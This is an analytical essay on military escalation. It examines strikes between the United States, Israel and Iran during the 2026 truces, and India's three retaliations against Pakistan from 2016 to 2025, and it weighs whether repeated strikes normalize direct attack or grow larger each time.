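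There is direct evidence that earlier strikes shaped Trump's expectations of the 2026 war, but those strikes were the ones of June 2025. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, warned Trump that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz. Trump assumed that the regime would give in first. According to the Irish Times, he seemed to expect a very quick war, and Iran's "tepid response" to the American bombing in June had strengthened that impression. His confidence had other sources too, including a January raid in which American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. Trump replied "Because it always is" when the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him how he knew that a war with Iran would be all right.

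This is the overconfidence that RANE had warned about in April 2024. It also shows a drawback of symbolic retaliation. Iran limited its reply to the United States to end the June war, and it succeeded, but its restraint also helped persuade Trump that he could attack Iran again with few consequences. A larger reply might have made him more cautious, or it might have prolonged the June war.

Some people in the room did not share Trump's conclusion. Caine also warned of American casualties and dwindling stocks of interceptors. Vance told associates that nobody could predict how Iran would retaliate once the survival of its regime was at stake. Reasoning from June was flawed because the United States had then bombed three nuclear sites but left Iran's leaders alive. Netanyahu's team had told Trump on 11 February that Iran was unlikely to strike American interests in neighbouring countries. But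 by early March Iranian attacks had killed six American troops, and satellite images later showed damage to at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites across the region.

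## Strikes traded during truces and talks in 2026

The ceasefire of 8 April 2026 halted the war that the United States and Israel had begun in February. Over the next eight months, however, American and Iranian forces struck each other during a truce, during peace talks and after the truce had collapsed. Israel and Iran also exchanged fire in June. These exchanges test the two claims better than the wars did, because most began as replies to a particular strike and many ended within days. But they came after a war, so each government already had forces in place and recent practice in using them.

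### Bombing under a ceasefire

The truce did not settle who controlled the Strait of Hormuz. Iran kept restricting traffic through it, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. *US and Iran exchange fire* (Ceder, 2026) reported that Iran fired missiles and drones at three American warships on 7 May, and that American forces hit Iranian military facilities the same day. Iran said the Americans had broken the truce first by attacking a tanker.

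On 25 May American forces attacked missile sites and boats that they said were laying mines near Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called this self-defence and said it was "using restraint during the ongoing ceasefire". Within days Iran fired a ballistic missile at an American base in Kuwait. Falling debris reportedly injured about five Americans and destroyed a surveillance drone.

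In April 2024 Israel and Iran both found it safer not to acknowledge the strike near Isfahan. Two years later a government could bomb another country's coast, announce it, and still maintain that a ceasefire was in force. This is strong evidence that the threshold had eroded. Neither side now treated an open strike as the end of the truce, so the limit had become something like "no strikes large enough to wreck the talks". That limit is as fragile as Schelling's "some gas", because each side has to guess how large a strike would be too large.

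The February war had already broken the threshold, though, so small steps did not cause most of this damage. The months that followed fit Kahn's doubt that a shattered convention can often be restored.

### Israel and Iran, 7–8 June

According to the Associated Press' *Israel says Iran launched missiles at it in first bombardment since ceasefire*, Iran fired missiles at Israel on 7 June for the first time since the ceasefire two months earlier. It had warned beforehand that an attack on Beirut would renew full-scale war across the Middle East.

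The dispute was over Lebanon. Iran believed the truce covered it, and Israel and the United States disagreed. Early on the 7th Hezbollah fired at two Israeli barracks. Israel then bombed what it called a command centre in Beirut's southern suburbs, killing two people and wounding 20. That night Iran launched 11 missiles at Israel, which intercepted them all. According to *Israel, Iran trade fire despite Trump's call for restraint* (2026), an AFP report in Naharnet, by Monday morning Israel had struck western and central Iran, including a petrochemical company at Mahshahr, and was intercepting a second Iranian wave. The Israeli strikes killed two Iranian soldiers. Iran then announced it had stopped, and Israel said it was stopping at Trump's request.

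Iran had threatened a regional war but fired 11 missiles, about a seventeenth of the number it fired in October 2024. Its reply also killed fewer people than the strike on Beirut, although it brought the fighting onto Israeli soil. Israel's reply did more damage and killed more people than Iran's attack. Hitting a petrochemical plant would have been a new kind of escalation in 2024, when Israel had agreed to leave oil sites alone, but Israeli and American aircraft had already bombed plants around Mahshahr during the war.

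Both governments now replied within hours, not days as in April 2024.

### The helicopter and the larger American strikes, 8–11 June

On 8 June an American Apache attack helicopter went down off Oman after colliding with an Iranian drone. Its crew survived. Trump blamed Iran, which denied that the collision was intentional. According to War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026), the United States then struck radar and air-defence sites, and Iran fired at American bases in the region. Up to that point the exchange was roughly military equipment for military equipment.

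On 10 and 11 June the United States went well beyond that, hitting many targets in southern Iran and around the strait. It fired 49 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first attack. A local official said damage to a waterworks had left about 20,000 people without drinking water. Iran fired at American bases and radars in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, damaged a radar station on Bahrain's highest mountain, and declared the strait closed indefinitely. Trump then cancelled further strikes, suggesting Iran had agreed to a deal. On 17 June he and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that gave negotiators 60 days to reach a final settlement.

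The American strikes grew because Trump was using force to get better terms, which had little to do with pressure to outdo Iran's strikes. Before the larger attack, he promised to hit Iran "very hard" because the negotiations were making too little progress. He might have used force for this purpose even if Iran had not fired at the bases.

It is hard to tell whether this worked. The memorandum came within a week, but Iran had also just closed the strait, which added to the economic pressure on Washington. War on the Rocks noted that Trump had already said more than three dozen times that a deal was nearly done.

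### Three views of the June exchange

Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the missiles of 7 June a "warning" and said that if Israel repeated its aggression, the next response would be broader, covering American and Israeli targets throughout the region. This extended the "new equation" of April 2024 to cover a suburb of Beirut.

Soon after the offer, and before the memorandum was signed, Israel bombed the same suburbs again. Iran does not appear to have fired at Israel in return. It had reasons to wait, including a nearly finished deal. But if Iran had fired its earlier missiles to reset deterrence, they deterred Israel for about a week at most.

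Israel said that Iran had made a "grave mistake". The case for replying was the same one the Jerusalem Post commentary had made in October 2024, now applied to Lebanon. By not responding, Israel would in effect have accepted that Iran could fire missiles whenever Israel fought Hezbollah. But a reply meant to stop direct attacks from becoming routine also adds to their number.

Trump wanted to protect the talks. He told Axios, as quoted by Naharnet, that "Israel had its strike and Iran had its strike" and that there was no need for another. When Biden asked Israel for restraint in April 2024, he argued instead that the defence had succeeded.

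Trump's rule only works if both sides agree on which strike came first. Trump counted the bombing of Beirut as Israel's turn, so he considered the two sides even. Israel regarded that bombing as its response to Hezbollah, so it saw the Iranian missiles as a new attack that still needed a reply. The disagreement had little to do with the size of the strikes. The rule also does much to normalize direct attacks, because it treats a missile attack on Israel as one side's turn, after which both sides can return to negotiating.

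### The collapse of the truce in July

The memorandum held for eight days. On 25 June an Iranian drone struck a ship in the strait, and the next day the United States hit Iranian missile, drone and radar sites (Sampson, 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*). The American attack was small, with six aircraft attacking four targets (Shalvey and El-Bawab, 2026, *US strikes included 6 aircraft attacking 4 targets*). After another alleged attack on a ship, the United States struck again, and Iran fired missiles and drones at bases in Kuwait and Bahrain. The two sides then agreed again to stop their attacks before new talks (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*).

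Trump was either losing patience with Iran or wanted it to think he was. He warned that the United States might be "forced to militarily complete the job", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US strikes Iran, explosions reported near Strait of Hormuz*.

In early July missiles hit commercial ships in the strait, including a Qatari gas tanker. Qatar and the United States blamed Iran, whose state television said one ship had ignored warnings. Washington withdrew permission for Iran to sell oil and, within a day or so, struck more than 80 targets, including air defences, coastal radars and dozens of small boats. Iran said it had hit 85 American military targets in Bahrain and Kuwait. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum "over".

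The provocation, an attack on merchant shipping, was much the same as in June, but the United States hit about twenty times as many targets. The ratio may exaggerate the difference, because one count may treat a whole site as one target while the other counts each radar or boat, but the change is too large for counting rules to explain. Later strikes hit about 90 targets, then about 140.

From mid-July the United States attacked on 13 consecutive nights. Iranian media reported strikes on railway bridges, including one in the north-eastern province of Golestan, far from the shipping lanes. After the first few days, Iran's health ministry counted 14 dead and 78 injured. Iran kept firing at bases in Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan. Its attacks on Jordan killed three American soldiers, and the Pentagon counted about 100 troops injured since the fighting resumed.

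Central Command said it was reducing Iran's ability to attack shipping, while Iran said it was retaliating for breaches of the truce. The American strikes on boats, radars and launchers fit Central Command's stated aim well, but those on bridges in the north-east fit it less well. Once the strikes became nightly, they were no longer strictly replies. The United States would probably have bombed on the ninth night whatever Iran had done on the eighth, so the rule that each strike is a multiple of the last no longer describes what happened.

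Iran's claim of 85 targets is a better sign of pressure to exceed the other side. It was slightly higher than the figure of more than 80 that Washington announced the same day. But the number was Iran's own, and a government that wants to look as if it has outdone its enemy can announce a higher number more easily than it can hit more targets.

The campaign stopped in late July without either side winning. The American ambassador to the United Nations said the pause would give diplomacy more room, and a senior Iranian official said Iran would hold its fire if the United States did. After six days the United States struck again in response to a foiled attack on Jordan. On 2 August Trump announced that he had called off what would have been the largest American operation since the Second World War, because Iran had asked for more time. Iran's armed forces called this a lie. Qatar had been trying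 to prevent the attack, and the Saudi crown prince had expressed concern about it.

Israel had stayed out while American aircraft bombed Iran every night in July, and its finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said that it would not join them. The United States and Iran exchanged strikes readily, but this did not automatically lead Israel and Iran to do the same, even though all three were in the same war.

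### Tankers and bases in September

Around the end of August, American forces hit two launchers on Larak Island, in the strait, saying that Iranian troops were preparing to use them to lay mines. Iran said it had retaliated against bases in Jordan and American forces in the United Arab Emirates. The United States then carried out wider strikes. Iran answered with missiles and drones, and Trump promised more strikes, according to the Associated Press's *US military completes latest strikes against Iran* (2026). Iranian state media said that one American strike had killed five people, two of them children, at a wedding in the coastal town of Kuhestak. Iran said that day's attacks had killed 18 people in total.

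Washington also announced a policy of "tanker for tanker". Taken literally, this is a promise to match, with a multiple of exactly 1. The numbers did not stay there:

- The United States said it had destroyed three tankers linked to the IRGC.
- The IRGC said it had targeted three tankers.
- The United States said it had destroyed five.
- The IRGC said it had struck eight.

This is the clearest series of increases in the two years of exchanges, and it is what we would expect if each side felt pressure to exceed the other's last strike. However, half of the figures are IRGC claims. The United States also said it was responding to missiles fired at its warships, not to attacks on tankers, so the two governments may not have been counting the same attacks as part of the exchange.

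Iran's salvos against Jordan also grew. Jordan counted 13 missiles in the first attack and 20 in a later one, and said the few it failed to intercept had landed on empty ground. Its account left out the damage at an air base there, where the later attack tore a wing off an American A-10 and lightly damaged about eight F-15s. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament and its chief negotiator, said the rules of the game had changed and warned that further American attacks would bring a faster, heavier and more painful response.

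### The limited exchange of 17 November

The exchange of fire two months later did not match Ghalibaf's warning. On 17 November the Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted an American radar at Bahrain's Sheikh Isa base. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack and knew of no damage or casualties. *US, Iran exchange fire despite talks with mediators* (Abdallah, Choukeir and Stewart, 2026) reported that American jets fired on a missile launch site on Qeshm Island later that day. An Iranian official said the American strike had damaged no infrastructure.

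Each side had attacked one military site, and each victim said nothing had happened. Victims have reason to play down damage, as Iran did after the Isfahan strike in 2024, but by any available measure the American reply was no larger than the attack it answered. An anonymous American official called the strike a response to Iranian aggression against American personnel and equipment. The Guards also used their attack on the radar to warn Bahrain about its alliance with Washington and its treatment of Shia clergy.

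Talks continued during the strikes. Iranian officials met Qatari mediators the same day, and Foreign Minister Araghchi was in Oman discussing how to prevent escalation. Abdallah and colleagues described the war as a stalemate. In late summer Rubio had told allies that the United States did not expect to resume major combat for the time being, and another official had said this would remain the case at least until the November elections. The elections had now passed, and voters angry about the war and energy prices had punished Trump's party.

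On 4 December the United States lost an F-16 near the strait. Iran's Mehr news agency reported that Iranian air defences had shot it down, while Iran's military suggested that another American jet had done so (Bickerton, 2026, *US F-16 crashes near Iran*). Trump said that something might have hit the aircraft or it might have had a fault. Two days later Central Command said a preliminary assessment indicated that another American aircraft had brought it down (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

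In June Trump had blamed Iran for an ambiguous loss and ordered strikes before the investigation was finished. In December he waited, and Iran's military chose not to claim a victory. The comparison is weak because an Iranian drone had in fact hit the helicopter in June, while American commanders may have suspected friendly fire from the start in December. But it shows that frequent fighting had not made retaliation automatic.

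As of 7 December, the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the war's first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### Frequent strikes of uneven size

The American strikes show the pattern most clearly, because Washington usually gave both a reason and some indication of size.

| Date in 2026 | Reason given | American strike |
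|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Missiles and drones fired at three warships | Military facilities |
| 8–9 June | Loss of a helicopter | Radar and air-defence sites |
| 10–11 June | Slow progress in talks | Many targets, with 49 cruise missiles in the first attack |
| 26 June | Drone attack on shipping | 4 targets |
| Early July | Missiles fired at tankers | Over 80 targets, later about 90 and about 140 |
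| 17 November | Attack on American personnel and equipment | 1 launch site |

The strikes grew larger in early June, shrank two weeks later, grew sharply in July, and were small again in November. The United States twice returned to small strikes after much larger ones, so a reply did not have to be larger than the one before it. The growth in July and again in September ended in a pause or a return to smaller strikes.

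The evidence better supports the claim that repeated strikes normalize direct attack than the claim that the strikes grow larger. In 2024 Iran fired missiles at Israel only after the killing of generals and, later, of Nasrallah. In June 2026 it did so after a strike that killed two people in Beirut. A drone attack on a merchant ship became enough for the United States to bomb Iran. Replies that had once taken days or weeks came within hours. The threshold can therefore wear down even while many of the strikes that cross it stay small.

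Two of these signs have another explanation. Forces already on alert in an unfinished war will reply faster than forces in peacetime, and to smaller provocations, even if their leaders are no more comfortable with direct attack than before. The strait also gave both sides something to fight over every day. Separating habit from circumstance would require seeing whether the same governments still struck each other this readily after a real settlement, which they had not reached.

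Nor had everyone else grown used to the strikes. Crude prices jumped after the exchange of 7–8 June and rose above $90 a barrel in early September, though part of this reflects the fear of losing oil supplies, which would persist however routine the strikes became. American voters had evidently not grown used to the strikes by November either. An Iranian fitness trainer from Ahvaz told AFP in June that she had "gone numb", but she was describing exhaustion with daily life.

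Small strikes can be dangerous even if they don't tend to grow, because any one of them could set off a much larger campaign. Suppose each exchange has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, whatever its size. The chance that at least one of ten exchanges does so is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real chance surely varies with the state of the talks and with who has just died. But little about the late June exchange, which involved four targets and ended in a quick agreement to stop, suggested that a similar attack on shipping would end the truce less than two weeks later.

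## India and Pakistan, 2016 to 2025

The exchanges between Iran and Israel took place during a wider regional war, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one strike on the next. India and Pakistan offer a clearer comparison because years passed between their crises. Three times since 2016, India has blamed Pakistan-based militants for a deadly attack in Kashmir and responded by openly using force in Pakistani-controlled territory, going further each time.

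The two countries have fought since 1947 over Kashmir, which is divided by a military boundary called the Line of Control. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), a history of these crises by a former Indian diplomat, describes how careful India used to be about crossing the line. When Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side near Kargil in 1999, India ordered its air force not to cross the line. After gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008, India did not strike. Indian soldiers did make small raids across the line, but the government kept quiet about them.

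### Three attacks and three replies

On 18 September 2016 four militants attacked an army camp at Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed 19 soldiers. Ten days later, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control at night, attacked places where they believed militants were gathering, and returned before dawn without losing anyone. India told Pakistan's military that the operation was over and then, in a departure from past practice, announced it to the press. Pakistan denied that any raid had happened and said artillery fire had killed two of its soldiers that night.

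Iran similarly played down the Isfahan strike in April 2024, but Israel had helped by saying nothing. India boasted about its attack, so a target can evidently play down a strike and avoid retaliating even when the attacker isn't silent. India's decision not to publish proof probably helped.

The 2019 crisis began on 14 February, when a suicide bomber drove into a convoy at Pulwama and killed at least 40 paramilitary troops (46 by Sood's count). On 26 February, twelve Indian jets bombed what India called a training camp at Balakot run by Jaish-e-Mohammed, the Pakistan-based group that had claimed the Pulwama attack. Balakot lies outside Kashmir, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistani aircraft crossed the Line of Control the next morning, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot in the air battle that followed. American officials then spent hours assuring each government that the other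 was not preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam. Early on 7 May, in an operation it named Sindoor, India struck five sites in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, the province that NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* calls the heartland of Pakistan's army. India had not hit targets as deep in Punjab as Muridke and Bahawalpur since the war of 1971. Pakistan shot down a disputed number of Indian jets that morning, and three nights of drone and missile attacks followed. Christopher Clary, a political scientist, reconstructs the fighting in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil war.

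| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on an army camp at Uri | Bombing of a convoy at Pulwama | Shooting of tourists near Pahalgam |
| Deaths in that attack | 19 | 40–46 | 26 |
| Days until India struck | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| India's first strike | Ground raids by five teams on five sites | Air strike on one site | Missiles, bombs, drones and artillery against nine sites |
| Depth | Just across the Line of Control | Beyond Kashmir | Punjab |
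| Pakistan's reply | None | Air raid the next day | Shot down jets, then three nights of drones and missiles |
| Length of the fighting | One night | Two days | Four days |
| Ending | India declared it over and Pakistan denied it | Pakistan returned the pilot after American diplomacy | Ceasefire after American diplomacy |

With each crisis, India's first strike reached deeper and used longer-range weapons, and Pakistan's reply grew too. The number of sites India attacked fell from five to one and then rose to nine, and the death toll of the attack that set off each crisis did not rise steadily either. Both air forces used aircraft more cautiously in 2025 than in 2019 because each feared the other's defences. Pilots flew into the other side's airspace in 2019, but the Stimson Center paper finds no evidence that any did so in 2025.

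### Whether the last response became a minimum

India's opening strikes don't quite fit the definition of pressure to exceed, because they responded to militant attacks and there was no Pakistani missile salvo to outdo. If Indian leaders felt such pressure, it was to exceed their own previous response.

The best evidence comes from Anil Chauhan, who held India's top military post in 2025 and spoke publicly about the planning in August 2026. He described a meeting on 29 April 2025 at which the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and his advisers decided to "teach Pakistan a big lesson" with an "unthinkable" response, according to The Pioneer's *Modi told forces to ‘teach Pakistan a big lesson’ after Pahalgam attack* (2026). The service chiefs had prepared something more modest, using drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and guided artillery shells. According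 to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, Modi then said he wanted something "big", and the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, insisted on adding the Jaish-e-Mohammed headquarters at Bahawalpur. Bahawalpur was out of range of the planned weapons, so India had to use its air force.

Here politicians enlarged a military plan because they wanted a larger strike. Chauhan's account of this is more direct than any account of the Israeli or Iranian deliberations in 2024. He did not say that anyone at the meeting used Balakot as the standard, but after 2019 Pakistan expected at least an air raid, so an "unthinkable" strike presumably had to go beyond that.

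The New Indian Express' *'Big lesson for Pakistan'* (2026) reports that Modi also told the commanders "we should have evidence". Critics had accused the air force of exaggerating the damage at Balakot, so that strike may have set a standard for proof as well as for size. Chauhan's account calls for some caution, because he gave it after retiring, at a think tank close to the Hindu nationalist movement, and a story about bold leaders suits the government.

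Outsiders easily predicted a larger Indian strike. Sood writes that after the strikes of 2016 and 2019, India was clearly going to use force, and the charged atmosphere meant it would do so on a larger scale. Clary recalls that after the Pahalgam attack, people debated only what form India's response would take and how large it would be.

On 15 October 2026 the Indian minister Rajnath Singh listed the operations that followed Uri, Pulwama and Pahalgam and promised that further terrorism from Pakistan would bring "a strike even bigger than the last time", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Rajnath Singh warns Pakistan of a bigger strike if terror attacks continue* (2026). His promise treats the last response as the minimum and so explicitly expresses pressure to exceed it, although it is also a threat meant to deter. Iran's chief of staff made a very similar promise in April 2024, but Iran did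 not keep it the first time it was tested. Singh's threat is more believable because India has twice gone further than the time before.

### Strike and reply inside the four days

The fighting of May 2025 also allows a test of the simple rule for growing strikes, since the two states now answered each other directly. A rough sequence can be built from the number of places attacked, using whichever side's count is available:

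| Strike | Places attacked | Multiple of the strike before |
|---|---|---|
| India, 7 May | 9 | – |
| Pakistan, night of 7–8 May | 15 | 1.7 |
| India, morning of 8 May | 11 | 0.7 |
| Pakistan, 8–9 May | 36 | 3.3 |
| India, 8–9 May | 4 | 0.1 |
| Pakistan, 9–10 May | 26 | 6.5 |
| India, 10 May | At least 11 | 0.4 |

By this measure, Pakistan's retaliation always exceeded the strike it answered, and India's never did. The pattern reverses when the strikes are measured by damage. After shooting down the jets, Pakistan did almost no visible damage to Indian military sites, while satellite images confirmed Indian hits at several Pakistani air bases. The counts are also partisan, since the 15 and 36 are Indian figures and the 26 is Pakistan's own claim. The order of events on the last night is uncertain.

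The more important growth was in the kind of target. India first struck buildings it linked to militants and deliberately avoided the Pakistani military. It then struck air-defence radars and finally air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan moved from drones to short-range ballistic missiles, which it had never before fired at India.

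Both governments said they were being proportionate, and both may have meant it. On 8 May Indian officials described their drone strikes as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied sending the drones that India was answering, so most Pakistanis saw India's strikes as a new attack. Even those who knew Pakistan had sent drones could object that India had hit Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, in return for attacks on much smaller places. As in Schelling's story of the Syrian guns, each side could describe its own action as equal to the other's.

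Chauhan said that a key principle was for India to deliver the final strike in any escalation, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026). Striking last does not require striking harder, since even a small strike can be the final one if the other side then stops. But if both governments insist on striking last, the exchange can end only when one gives way or when each believes it has delivered the final strike.

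Something like the latter may have happened on 10 May. Clary thinks that neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was" after a night of overlapping attacks, and that Pakistan's commanders may have felt they had made their point before they knew how little they had hit. In June 2026, by contrast, Trump and Israel disagreed about whose turn it was, which helped keep the exchange going.

### India's "new normal" and the reaction abroad

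Two days after the ceasefire, Modi announced a policy for future attacks. According to the official summary on PMINDIA, his office's website, he said that India will answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, will not let nuclear threats deter it, and will no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that shelter them. He called this "a new normal" and said that India had only suspended its operation. He also put Sindoor in a series with the 2016 raids and Balakot, according to The News Minute's *Operation Sindoor May 12 LIVE*.

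Few leaders have endorsed normalization so explicitly. Iran's "new equation" of April 2024 was a similar pledge, but Iran had no earlier direct attacks on Israel, whereas Modi was describing what India had already done three times. The third part of the policy also loosens India's limit on striking military targets, which it had kept until the second day of the 2025 fighting. If Pakistan's government counts as a terrorist sponsor, India's next opening strike could hit military targets, which is also how Sood reads the policy.

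Pakistan has not accepted the new rule. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who long ran its nuclear forces, said of the Balakot crisis that "no new normal was allowed to prevail", because Pakistan's air raid had restored the balance. The events of 2025 count against his claim, since the raid did not stop India from striking again with greater force.

Foreign governments reacted mildly to India's first strikes in each crisis. In 2016 no Western government criticised the raids, and the United States did not intervene. In 2019 American officials intervened only after Pakistan had retaliated and both sides were talking about nuclear weapons. In 2025 most governments accepted India's view that Pakistan was responsible for the Pahalgam attack, though India had released little evidence. Vice-President Vance said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". He phoned Modi a day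 later, after new intelligence alarmed American officials.

So other governments seem to have come to accept Indian strikes, but not exchanges of strikes between India and Pakistan. Habit may not explain this, because a government that wanted India's friendship would have been lenient even toward a first strike. India had become a more valuable partner to the United States since 2008, and Washington had lost patience with Pakistan for sheltering the Taliban.

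### Do three crises make a series?

Many analysts think each crisis now starts at a higher level of escalation than the last. A commentary in the Bangladesh Post describes the threshold as gradually eroding from Kargil onwards, although it wrongly calls the 2016 ground raids missile strikes. The Stimson Center paper predicts that future crises will keep getting more severe.

Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, however, because three strikes of unrelated size would still come out in rising order one time in six. The pattern also depends on the starting point. South Asian Voices (2025) traces India's search for ways to punish Pakistan back to 2001, when an attack on the Indian parliament led to a huge mobilisation. It lasted for months, cost about $1.5 billion and caused 798 casualties without an invasion. India's first response was therefore its largest in troops or money. The responses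 rise steadily only when measured by how far India struck into Pakistan, which is the relevant measure for a threshold but not for every claim about growing force.

Modi was also prime minister in all three crises. The biggest change, from no open strike to an open one, came after his party took office in 2014, having promised a tougher foreign policy. Upcoming elections alone don't explain the difference, since both the government that held back after Mumbai and Modi's government when it bombed Balakot faced a general election within months. The series might therefore reflect one leader's preferences rather than a process that would continue under another. Sood argued, however, that after 2019 any Indian government would find it hard to rely on diplomacy alone. That claim is untested because no one else has been prime minister since.

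New weapons explain part of why the strikes reached deeper. After the Mumbai attacks, some officials in Delhi believed that India could not hit the headquarters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group responsible, without killing bystanders. In 2025 India hit that headquarters, at Muridke, with precision weapons. Several of the systems the two sides used that May were in neither arsenal in 2019. But the planning meeting suggests that weapons were not the main cause. The commanders' original plan used the air force less, and the politicians chose the distant target first and then accepted the aircraft it required.

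The triggers also varied, but their differences do not explain why the strikes grew larger. Pahalgam killed fewer people than Pulwama and far fewer than Mumbai. Its victims were civilians, however, and survivors said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men, which may have angered Indians more than a larger number of dead soldiers would have. A smaller provocation than Mumbai was enough for an open strike, as normalization implies, but the provocations did not get steadily smaller across the three crises.

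India also took longer to respond to each attack, striking after ten days in 2016, twelve in 2019 and fifteen in 2025. The interval between strikes grew from 29 months before Balakot to more than six years before Sindoor, and a ceasefire on the Line of Control held for about four of those years, starting in February 2021. These intervals reflect how often militants carried out large attacks more than how willing India was to respond, but they do rule out a process that speeds up by itself.

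Iran's October 2024 barrage came less than six months after its April exchange with Israel ended. The same commanders were in charge, and the April failure was fresh in their minds. India and Pakistan had six years to buy new weapons, so changes in military technology could explain more of the growth in their strikes between 2019 and 2025. The old threshold also had time to recover, but apparently did not. After Pahalgam, hardly anyone asked whether India would strike Pakistan. A precedent can evidently last for years without being repeated, as Schelling thought the precedent of not using nuclear weapons had done.

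Nuclear weapons might also encourage non-nuclear strikes to grow. South Asian Voices cites the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that lower levels of force look safer when two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) likewise links limited exchanges below the nuclear threshold to the unprecedented conventional fighting of that May. Strikes could then grow even if neither side needed to outdo the last one, since each crisis that ends safely suggests there is still room below that threshold. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* compares the two governments to people on a slope in thick fog, who can learn how steep it is only by taking another step.

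The case that the strikes are escalating is therefore reasonable but not strong. India has crossed a new geographic line each time, its leaders wanted the 2025 strike to be big, and its defence minister has promised to go further. But these three crises are not enough to establish whether this would have happened under a different prime minister or with the weapons of 2016. Statistical studies of many rivalries, including this one, can better separate such causes.

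### Changes since the ceasefire

When Singh listed India's retaliations in October 2026, Sindoor was still the latest. Hindustan Times' *Op Sindoor drew non-negotiable red line on terrorism* (2026) reports that on 1 November he again called the operation a "non-negotiable red line" on terrorism. The declared policy has thus hardened, though the strikes stopped a year and a half ago.

Both sides have been preparing for another conflict. Bommakanti (2026) writes in *Post Sindoor* that Pakistan's leaders concluded they needed stronger conventional forces. In an essay quoted in Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn*, the South Asia specialist Elizabeth Threlkeld expects "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains". She also doubts that Washington could calm a new crisis as effectively, given its friction with Delhi. She bases her forecast partly on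 each military fixing what went wrong last time, as Iran did between its April and October 2024 attacks.

India's new rule may also have changed how militants operate. *Operation Sindoor effect* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that Indian officials, who have an interest in saying so, claim Pakistan now works harder to hide its links to attacks in India. If they are right, the threat of an automatic strike has made it harder to identify who is responsible, and an Indian government under pressure to respond would have to act on weaker evidence.

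According to The Caravan, Chauhan said in his lecture that one weapon's unpredictable performance had caused a strike on nuclear infrastructure at Kirana Hills, which India's air force had denied hitting in May 2025. Clary had found very little evidence of such a strike at the time. If it did happen, India accidentally hit the most sensitive kind of target in Pakistan during an operation that both governments later presented as well controlled. The security analyst Jennylyn Gleave, quoted in Al Majalla's *Are India and Pakistan heading for renewed war?*, says the lesson of 2025 seems to have been that "escalation can be controlled", but warns that this depended on timing, leaders and foreign intervention that may be absent next time.

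## Two exchanges that ended after one round

India went further each time it struck Pakistan, and Iran and Israel went from single nights of missiles to a twelve-day war. People study these cases because the violence grew, so they are a poor guide to how often that happens. Iran has twice in recent years traded open strikes with another state and stopped after one round. In January 2020 the United States killed an Iranian general, and Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. In January 2024 Iran bombed what it called militants in Pakistan, and Pakistan did the same in Iran.

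### What a list of growing exchanges leaves out

A researcher who collects only exchanges that escalated cannot learn how often exchanges escalate, and may mistake a common feature for a cause. Suppose leaders promised to hit back harder in 9 of 10 exchanges that escalated and in 27 of 30 that did not. The share is 90% in both groups, so the promises don't help predict escalation, but a researcher who saw only the first group might think they caused it.

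Those numbers are invented, but both sides did make many threats in January 2020. Trump threatened to hit 52 targets in Iran, and Khamenei promised "forceful revenge". In a statement collected by The Iran Primer, the secretary of Iran's security council said that even the weakest of 13 revenge plans could be a "historic nightmare for the Americans". These threats were at least as lurid as Iran's in April 2024, and no larger second round followed.

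Provocations that draw no military reply are even easier to overlook. In 1998 the Taliban killed Iranian diplomats and a journalist at a consulate in Afghanistan. Iran mobilised its forces, then stood down and armed the Taliban's Afghan enemies instead, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Retaliation*. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and Trump refused to authorise air strikes. In *Death of a warlord*, Freedman (2020) thinks this restraint emboldened Tehran, which came to see Trump as "big on boasts but short on action". If he is right, an exchange that ends without a military reply can still help cause the next one.

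### The United States and Iran, January 2020

The two weeks before Iran's missile attack looked like a textbook case of escalation. In late December 2019 a rocket attack on a base in Iraq, apparently by an Iranian-backed militia, killed an American contractor. The United States bombed militia bases in Iraq and Syria, killing 25 fighters, and a crowd of the militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, head of the Quds Force and widely considered the most powerful man in Iran after Khamenei. The exchange lasted one round only if the count starts with his death, because the attacks had been escalating since December before they suddenly stopped.

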